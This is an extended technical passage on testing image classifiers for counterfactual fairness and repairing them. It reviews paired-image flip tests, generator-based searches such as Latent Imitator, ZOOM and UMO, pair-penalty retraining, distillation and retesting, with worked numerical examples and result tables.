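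A tester can distinguish discrimination from fragility by running the same search, with the same limits, on control pairs. If a noise search flips 620 of 1,000 skin-tone pairs and 600 of 1,000 control pairs, most of the 620 flips probably reflect fragility. The tester can also check the direction of the flips. If the darker face loses the label "smiling" first in 315 pairs and the lighter face does so first in 305, there is little sign of discrimination. A split of 560 to 60 would be strong evidence of discrimination, provided that the edited images in the control pairs did not show a similar imbalance.

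It helps to also record the pairs in which both images change their label together, since a search for pairs with different labels ignores them. Li, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* that a text classifier can be wrong about both versions of a sentence and still look fair, because it gives them the same answer. They also warn that many fairness searches increase the difference between two outputs without making sure that the meaning stays the same, so the correct answer may change during the search. For a smile detector, the equivalent is noise or editing that gradually removes the smile.

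Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, propose a test aimed directly at the protected attribute. They train a second model to predict the attribute and compare its gradient with the classifier's. If g is the classifier's gradient and a is the attribute model's, the measure for a single attribute is

(g · a)/(a · a),

which estimates how much the classifier's score changes when the predicted attribute rises by one unit. Take an image with only two pixels, with g = (0.1, 0.2) and a = (0, 0.5). The measure is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, so raising the predicted attribute by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.04. If g were (0.2, 0), the measure would be zero. The classifier would still react to the first pixel, but that pixel has nothing to do with the attribute.

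This is a sensible way to tell fragility from discrimination, and it needs no generator. For photographs, however, it depends on the attribute model responding to visible features such as skin or jawline. The gradient of an ordinary image network often looks like noise, and if the attribute model's gradient does too, the test would have the same weakness as NeuronFair's pairs.

Fragility can itself be a fairness problem. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes how some groups can lie closer to a classifier's decision boundary than others, and measures this by the share of each group that is more than a given distance from the boundary. If a little camera noise changed the answer for 20% of darker-skinned people and 5% of lighter-skinned people, the classifier would serve the first group worse. The tester should report this as a difference between groups.

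### Latent Imitator

Xiao and colleagues wanted to find cases that could plausibly occur in real life. Their method changes the latent code of a generator instead of adding noise to pixels, so every result is an image the generator can produce. It needs the classifier's outputs but not its gradients, so it also works on a commercial service that returns scores.

The method first builds a surrogate boundary, a simple stand-in for the classifier's real decision boundary:

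1. Generate a large number of images from random codes and run the classifier on them.
2. Keep the codes for which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7, and balance the two labels.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's label from the code.

The result is a flat boundary, w · z + b = 0, like those used to build grids of synthetic faces. Here, though, it separates the classifier's own two answers. If w has length 1, the method can move any code z onto the boundary in one step:

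z₀ = z − (w · z + b)w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and z = (3, 4), w·z + b equals 4, so z₀ = z − 4w = (0.6, 0.8). The real boundary is curved and z₀ may miss it slightly, so the method also tries a point 0.3 units away on each side, (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56). For each candidate, the tester changes the protected attribute and checks whether the label flips.

Xiao and colleagues tested their method mostly on four tabular datasets, covering income, credit, bank marketing and medical spending. On the income data, it found an average of 56,637 discriminatory rows with the fitted boundary, compared with 8,418 with a random one. The rows also resembled the real data more closely than those from the other methods, scoring 80–83% on a measure of similarity, compared with 41–74%.

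The evidence on images comes from a single trial, in which Xiao and colleagues searched for an hour using a smile detector trained on CelebA and an existing face generator. They changed gender by moving each face's code across a second boundary, which separates male from female faces. The detector's answer changed in about 5,000 of the 50,000 cases, or 10%. These faces were chosen because the detector was expected to be unsure about them, so the rate for ordinary faces could be very different.

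In the examples that Xiao and colleagues show, the detector labels the men "not smiling" and the women "smiling". They conclude that it favours women. But women smile more often than men in CelebA, so the edit may also have widened the smiles. Xiao and colleagues do not describe a human check of the mouths or the kind of balancing that Denton and colleagues used against this problem. On faces so close to the decision boundary, even a very slight change of expression could flip the label.

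### Searching with words

The methods described so far start with one protected attribute, but *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) introduced ZOOM, which searches over any list of features that a tester can describe in words. ZOOM uses CLIP, which converts text and pictures into comparable lists of numbers. Subtracting CLIP's numbers for "a face" from those for "a face with eyeglasses" gives a direction for eyeglasses, which ZOOM translates into a change in the settings of a StyleGAN generator.

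Each feature has a weight that sets how much of it to add or remove. ZOOM adjusts the weights to minimise

α × target loss + β × structure loss + γ × attribute loss.

ZOOM's target loss falls as the classifier moves towards the opposite answer. The structure loss penalises changes to the general look of the picture, and the attribute loss uses CLIP to penalise changes in the feature the classifier should detect. For example, when ZOOM tests an eyeglasses detector, it may thicken the eyebrows but should not add glasses. ZOOM uses the classifier's gradients, so the tester needs access to the network's internals.

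For a single feature, ZOOM reports the average change in the classifier's score at the point where the search has moved it furthest. This figure shows which features influence the score most, but it is a worst case and ignores the direction of the change. For several features together, ZOOM reports a flip rate. The table shows how that rate grew for one classifier that labels faces "young" or "senior".

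| Features and search effort | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin, pointy nose | 61.95 |
| Beard added to the list | 72.08 |
| Smiling added | 87.47 |
| Lipstick added | 90.96 |
| More search steps (200) | 92.91 |

The last row differs from the first because the search had more ways to change the picture and more time to find one that altered the classifier's output, not because the classifier became less fair.

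To test ZOOM on a known bias, the researchers trained an age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without them, and only 100 of each opposite combination. ZOOM correctly identified bangs as the most influential feature. In a study with 34 people, participants judged that the edited human faces kept their true label in about 94% of answers in one group and 91% in the other. The remaining 6–9% matter for a fairness test because a search may favour edits that change the true label. The researchers used CLIP both to guide the edits and to check that only the intended feature had changed, so an error in CLIP could affect both steps.

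ZOOM can find a feature only if the tester thinks to list it. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents UMO, a method that works without such a list. UMO searches the latent space of a StyleGAN or a diffusion model for several directions that change the classifier's prediction, then names them. To name a direction, it takes the difference between the CLIP embeddings of the original and edited images and finds the closest match among features suggested by GPT-4.

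Wang and colleagues planted biases in three classifiers. UMO ranked smiling first for a gender classifier trained mostly on smiling men and unsmiling women, and lipstick first for a biased eyeglasses detector. For an age classifier biased by bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second. Wang and colleagues call brown hair a real bias in the data, since 85.82% of brown-haired people in CelebA have the label "young". They do not give the share for people without brown hair, so the figure alone does not show that brown-haired people are more likely to have that label.

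They also removed each part of the search in turn. Without the CLIP loss that preserves the true label, the search on the gender classifier changed the person's apparent gender. The classifier's output then changed, as it should have, so the resulting pairs gave no information about bias.

A successful edit by ZOOM or UMO may combine lipstick, hair and expression, so neither method is a paired-image test of a protected attribute. They are more useful before the main test, for finding features the tester has forgotten, such as the unrated earrings in the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Once a search has identified a feature, the tester can vary it separately in ordinary pairs and measure its flip rate.

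## Retraining on pairs and measuring the gap between groups

A developer whose classifier flips too often can retrain it on pairs. This usually lowers the flip rate, but it may not bring the two groups' error rates closer together.

### Two ways to train on pairs

The simpler fix is to add counterfactual images to the training set. If a photograph of a woman has the label "blond", the version in which she looks like a man gets the same label. Training then corrects mistakes on either image but never compares the two.

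The other repair is a penalty like the one Dash and colleagues used on CelebA. Training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖²,

where xᵢ is one of N training photographs, xᵢ′ is its counterfactual image, and λ is again the strength of the penalty. f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers from one of its last layers. It can also be the raw scores for the labels. If the raw scores are (2.0, −1.0) for one image and (1.4, −0.7) for the other, the pair adds 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. A pair with identical scores adds nothing, even if both labels are wrong.

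Garg and colleagues compared the two repairs on text classifiers, using the absolute difference in raw scores as the penalty. When they swapped identity words in harmless comments, an ordinary classifier's score changed by 0.140 on average. Adding altered comments to the training set reduced the average change only to 0.127, while a strong penalty reduced it to 0.002.

### Fewer flips but no smaller gap

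Jung and colleagues tried both repairs on photographs, training one set of classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA and another to recognise smiles in LFW. They measured flips on their human-checked pairs, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, and measured accuracy and equalised odds on the original test photographs. The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in detection rate or in false-alarm rate, whichever is larger. All figures are averages over four training runs.

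| Training | CelebA accuracy (%) | CelebA flip rate (%) | CelebA gap (points) | LFW accuracy (%) | LFW flip rate (%) | LFW gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited images added | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Pair penalty | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

On CelebA, the pair penalty removed three-quarters of the flips, but the gap between men and women rose by about four points. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the gap probably comes from blond men whose hair colour the classifier misses.

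The four-point increase in the gap could be chance, since the ordinary classifier's gap had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between training runs. The rise of 1.1 points on LFW could also be chance. But a large drop in flips clearly did not bring a large drop in the gap.

On the counterfactual images in CelebA-CF, the ordinary classifier was right 77.22% of the time and the one trained with the pair penalty 75.21%. The classifier trained with the penalty changed its answer on only 2.53% of pairs, so its accuracy on the matching originals must be within 2.53 points of 75.21%, provided the edits didn't change hair colour. It gave both images the same answer in nearly every pair, but for about a quarter of the pairs that answer was wrong.

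### How hair length keeps the gap open

Jung and colleagues attribute the gap between groups to features such as hair length, which are the same in both images of a pair because they are only correlated with sex. A classifier can therefore use hair length to predict hair colour without its prediction changing between the two images.

Suppose a classifier adds up points and answers "blond" if the total is above zero. Blond hair adds 1 point. A feminine face adds 1 and a masculine face subtracts 1. Long hair adds 1.5 and short hair subtracts 1.5. Training on pairs then removes the points for the face and changes nothing else. These are the scores for four blond people in this invented example.

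| Blond person | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, long hair | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Woman, short hair | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Man, long hair | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Man, short hair | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Before retraining, changing the short-haired woman into a man changes the classifier's answer, but afterwards the answer is the same within every pair. However, if 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the retrained classifier detects 80% of the blond women and 10% of the blond men, a gap of 70 percentage points. It also misses the short-haired blond women, whom it used to classify correctly.

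Jung and colleagues tested this explanation by editing hair length in 160 photographs from CelebA-CF. They painted rough strokes by hand, using the hair colour to lengthen hair and the background colour to shorten it, and the diffusion model SDEdit turned the strokes into realistic pictures. Changing the hair length flipped the ordinary classifier's answer in 15.27% of cases and the pair-penalty classifier's answer in 20.37%.

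Some of those flips may be legitimate, since short hair shows less of its colour. There was also no control edit. Jung and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment on pictures of animals and vehicles. They used added noise as the "protected attribute" and altered contrast as the correlated feature, so they could change either one exactly. When the two were strongly correlated, the pair penalty cut the flip rate for noise from 17.90% to 2.05%, but the flip rate for contrast rose from 21.38% to 41.46%.

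They suggest that a network which can no longer use one easy clue relies more heavily on the others. That may be true, but the flips alone don't prove it. In the example above, hair is worth 1.5 points throughout, yet changing its length flips the answer only for men before training and for everyone afterwards. This is because the face outweighed the hair for everyone else until training removed the face's effect. Alavi proves that this can happen in a simple linear model, where training against one misleading clue never lowers accuracy for the worst-off group but can lower it for others.

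### The bound and its proof

The same reasoning lies behind the upper limit that Jung and colleagues prove for the gap of a counterfactually fair classifier. Let A be the protected attribute, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction. X_Y is the part of the image that shows the true label, and X_G is the part that shows the correlated feature, such as hair length. For any true label y and any prediction y′,

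|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|.

The left side is the gap. The right side is the most that changing the hair length, from X_G to X_G′, can alter the chance of the prediction, averaged over all the ways the true label can look. The proof has four steps:

1. A counterfactually fair classifier does not react to the part of the image that shows sex, so its output depends only on X_Y and X_G.
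2. Among people with the same true label, X_Y is distributed in the same way in both groups and is unrelated to X_G.
3. The groups can therefore differ only in their mix of hair lengths. For each version of X_Y, the gap is the difference between two averages of the same outputs, one weighted by the women's mix and the other by the men's.
4. Two such averages can't be further apart than the two most different outputs, which gives the maximum.

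In the example, changing the hair length changes the classifier's answer for every blond person, so the limit is 100 points. The actual gap is 70 points because the shares of men and women with long hair differ by that much. A low limit guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the limit is high. In this example, it would be zero if men and women had the same mix of hair lengths.

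The second step is doubtful for hair colour, because hair length affects how much colour is visible. It is more plausible for smiles.

### When counterfactual fairness does imply group fairness

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, reach a more hopeful result under stricter conditions. They assume that:

- nothing else in the causal model causes the protected attribute or shares a hidden cause with it
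- the attribute and the true label are associated without either affecting the other
- no causal effects happen to cancel out exactly.

Which group definition then matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the association between attribute and label got into the data. Anthis and Veitch work through three cases:

- **Measurement error:** the attribute affects the recorded label but not the truth, as when police record more of the crimes committed by one race. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
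- **Selection on the label:** the attribute and the label both affect who gets into the data. For example, sick people and richer people may be more likely to have laboratory tests. The equivalent is equalised odds.
- **Selection on the predictors:** the attribute and the other recorded characteristics affect who gets in, as when a bank has data only on people who chose to be its customers. The equivalent is calibration, meaning that among people with the same prediction, the true label is equally common in both groups.

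They checked this on census data after adding an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias. The table gives each gap, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.06 | 81.58 |
| Selection on the label | 13.21 | 0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

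In each row, the predicted gap nearly disappears and the other gaps remain. This confirms the mathematics, but the data were built to meet its conditions.

Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalised odds only if any link between the attribute and the parts of the input it does not affect runs through the true label. Photographs usually don't meet this condition. Hair length violates it, because long hair is more common among women whether or not they are blond. The two results are therefore compatible. A tester who relies on Anthis and Veitch's result has to argue that nothing like hair length, lighting or clothing differs between the groups.

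### Distillation from an ordinary classifier

To reduce both flips and the gap, Jung and colleagues use knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Their teacher is an ordinarily trained classifier, chosen because it reacted less to hair length than the one with the pair penalty. For each pair, they average the teacher's representations of the two images,

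tᵢ = ½ (f_T(xᵢ) + f_T(xᵢ′)),

and train the student to match that average on both images by adding

μ × (1/2N) Σ (‖f(xᵢ) − tᵢ‖² + ‖f(xᵢ′) − tᵢ‖²)

to the ordinary loss and the pair penalty. Sharing one target pulls the two images together, and taking the target from the teacher is meant to stop the student from relying more on hair.

The table compares the result with reweighting, an older method that needs no pairs. Reweighting gives each training photograph a weight so that sex and the label are no longer associated.

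| Training | CelebA accuracy (%) | CelebA flip rate (%) | CelebA gap (points) | LFW accuracy (%) | LFW flip rate (%) | LFW gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| Reweighting and pair penalty | 95.19 | 4.67 | 25.56 | 90.87 | 15.24 | 6.16 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

On CelebA, distillation cut the gap from 47.10 to 13.23 points, far more than the variation between runs could explain. It also more than halved the flip rate. Changing the hair length flipped the distilled model's answer in 10.85% of cases, compared with 15.27% for the teacher.

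Distillation lowered accuracy on the CelebA test photographs from 95.53% to 93.08%, or from about 45 mistakes per 1,000 photographs to 69. But those photographs have the same imbalance as the training photographs, so a classifier can score higher on them by guessing that men aren't blond. On the edited images in CelebA-CF, distillation raised accuracy from 77.22% to 90.08%. Anthis and Veitch found a similar pattern in their measurement-error data, where the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (76.95% against 82.83%) but more accurate once the bias was gone (82.04% against 80.31%).

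It isn't clear why distillation works so well. The student reacted to hair less than the teacher did, but imitating the teacher could explain only why it didn't react more. In the points example, averaging the teacher's scores gives 2.5 for long hair and −0.5 for short hair, the same scores that training on pairs produced, so distillation would gain nothing. The choice of teacher matters, since the gap on CelebA was 34.49 points when the teacher was a pair-penalty classifier.

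Reweighting is worth trying first because it needs few resources. On CelebA it halved both the flip rate and the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy, but it had little effect on LFW.

Another option is to make pairs for the correlated feature too, so that the training set includes the same blond man with short and long hair. Alavi tested this on photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark could each mislead the classifier. Editing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds for which only the watermark was misleading. Editing both raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%.

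This requires knowing which features to edit. Jung and colleagues look for them by training a linear classifier to predict each feature from the pair-penalty network's internal representation. It could detect hats (72.6% accuracy), fringes (68.1%) and hair length (64.9%), all strongly associated with sex in CelebA. It could barely detect pale skin (50.8%), so that feature is less likely to be responsible.

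Faulty pairs may do more harm in training than in testing. In the noise-and-contrast experiment, distillation still worked fairly well when 60% of the training pairs were faulty. The flip rate stayed at about 3%, and the gap rose from 7.30 to 14.94 points, still below the ordinary classifier's 27.46. Alavi found more damage when the faulty edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When 10% of the edits had this fault, accuracy for the worst-off group was 96.9% without a penalty for inconsistency and 85.9% with one. A developer who uses such a penalty should therefore have people check at least a sample of the training pairs for edits that change the true label.

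### Adversarial noise instead of edited faces

Generators can bring their own biases into the training set. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, shows that StyleGAN2 adds bigger smiles and darker lipstick when making faces more feminine, so its images would be poor data for retraining a biased smile detector. The proposed alternative, first published in *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement* (2024), uses no generator.

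The method adds a second classifier that predicts sex and shares all but the last layer of the smile detector. It then changes each photograph slightly so that the sex classifier makes a mistake:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the sex classifier's loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. With ε at 0.001 or 0.01, the face looks much the same to a person. If the smile detector relies on the same internal signals as the sex classifier, its answer may change too. Shukla then trains the detector further on the original and altered images with their true smile labels, going from easy to hard within each batch.

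The table gives results on CelebA. The gap here is the sum of the differences between groups in detection rate and false-alarm rate, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Jung and colleagues.

| Label | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 84.29 | 91.91 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Big nose | 80.77 | 82.05 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
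| Wavy hair | 81.15 | 82.01 | 34.7 | 34.0 |

The method clearly improved the smile detector, but it did little for wavy hair and slightly widened the gap for big noses. Even the gain on smiles is hard to attribute to the noise alone, because the starting accuracy of 84.29% is low for this task (Denton and colleagues' detector reached 89.3%) and Shukla gives no result for a detector trained for the same extra time on unaltered photographs. The easy-to-hard order mattered little, since a random order gave a gap of 5.5 points.

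This approach avoids adding a generator's stereotypes but, like NeuronFair's noise, it lacks the visible change that makes a pair meaningful. The results cover gaps between groups, not changes in prediction on realistic edited faces, so they don't show that the detector would pass a paired-image test. The developer needs labels for the protected attribute and access to the network's weights. Shukla acknowledges that biases already in the classifier can remain.

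### Retesting after the repair

The retest needs a different editor and new photographs of people who are not in the training set. Jung and colleagues used the same editor, InstructPix2Pix, and the same instructions to make their training and test pairs. The editor may leave similar traces in every picture it edits, and a classifier can learn to ignore those traces. If the flip rate after a repair is 3% with the old editor and 9% with a new one, the 3% is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real people.

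It also helps to test changes that were not in the training pairs. When Garg and colleagues did this with identity words, the strong penalty cut the average score difference from 0.140 to 0.002 for words used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for words held back. A classifier retrained on moderate changes of skin tone could likewise be tested on larger ones.

The tester should run the old and new classifiers on the same pairs, including pairs that did not flip before, which DeepFAIT's validation set left out. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 pairs flipped before the repair and 35 flip after it, and that 25 of those 35 also flipped before. The repair fixed 55 pairs and broke 10. McNemar's statistic is (55 − 10)²/65, or about 31, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

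Tests should compare scores as well as labels. When Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight misleading clues, changing any one clue rarely changed the label because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on label changes found none of the clues in three of five runs, while a test based on score changes found all eight.

Finally, the tester should measure each group's error rates on real, unedited photographs, counting missed cases and false alarms separately. The photographs should come from the setting where the classifier will be used, and there must be enough of them to estimate each group's error rates precisely. If the classifier misses 10 of 50 blond men, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 11% to 33%. Splitting the results by features that the pairs held fixed, such as hair length, is also useful. If error rates are high for short-haired people of both sexes, a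 stronger pair penalty is unlikely to help, and the developer should add photographs of short-haired people or pairs that differ in hair length.
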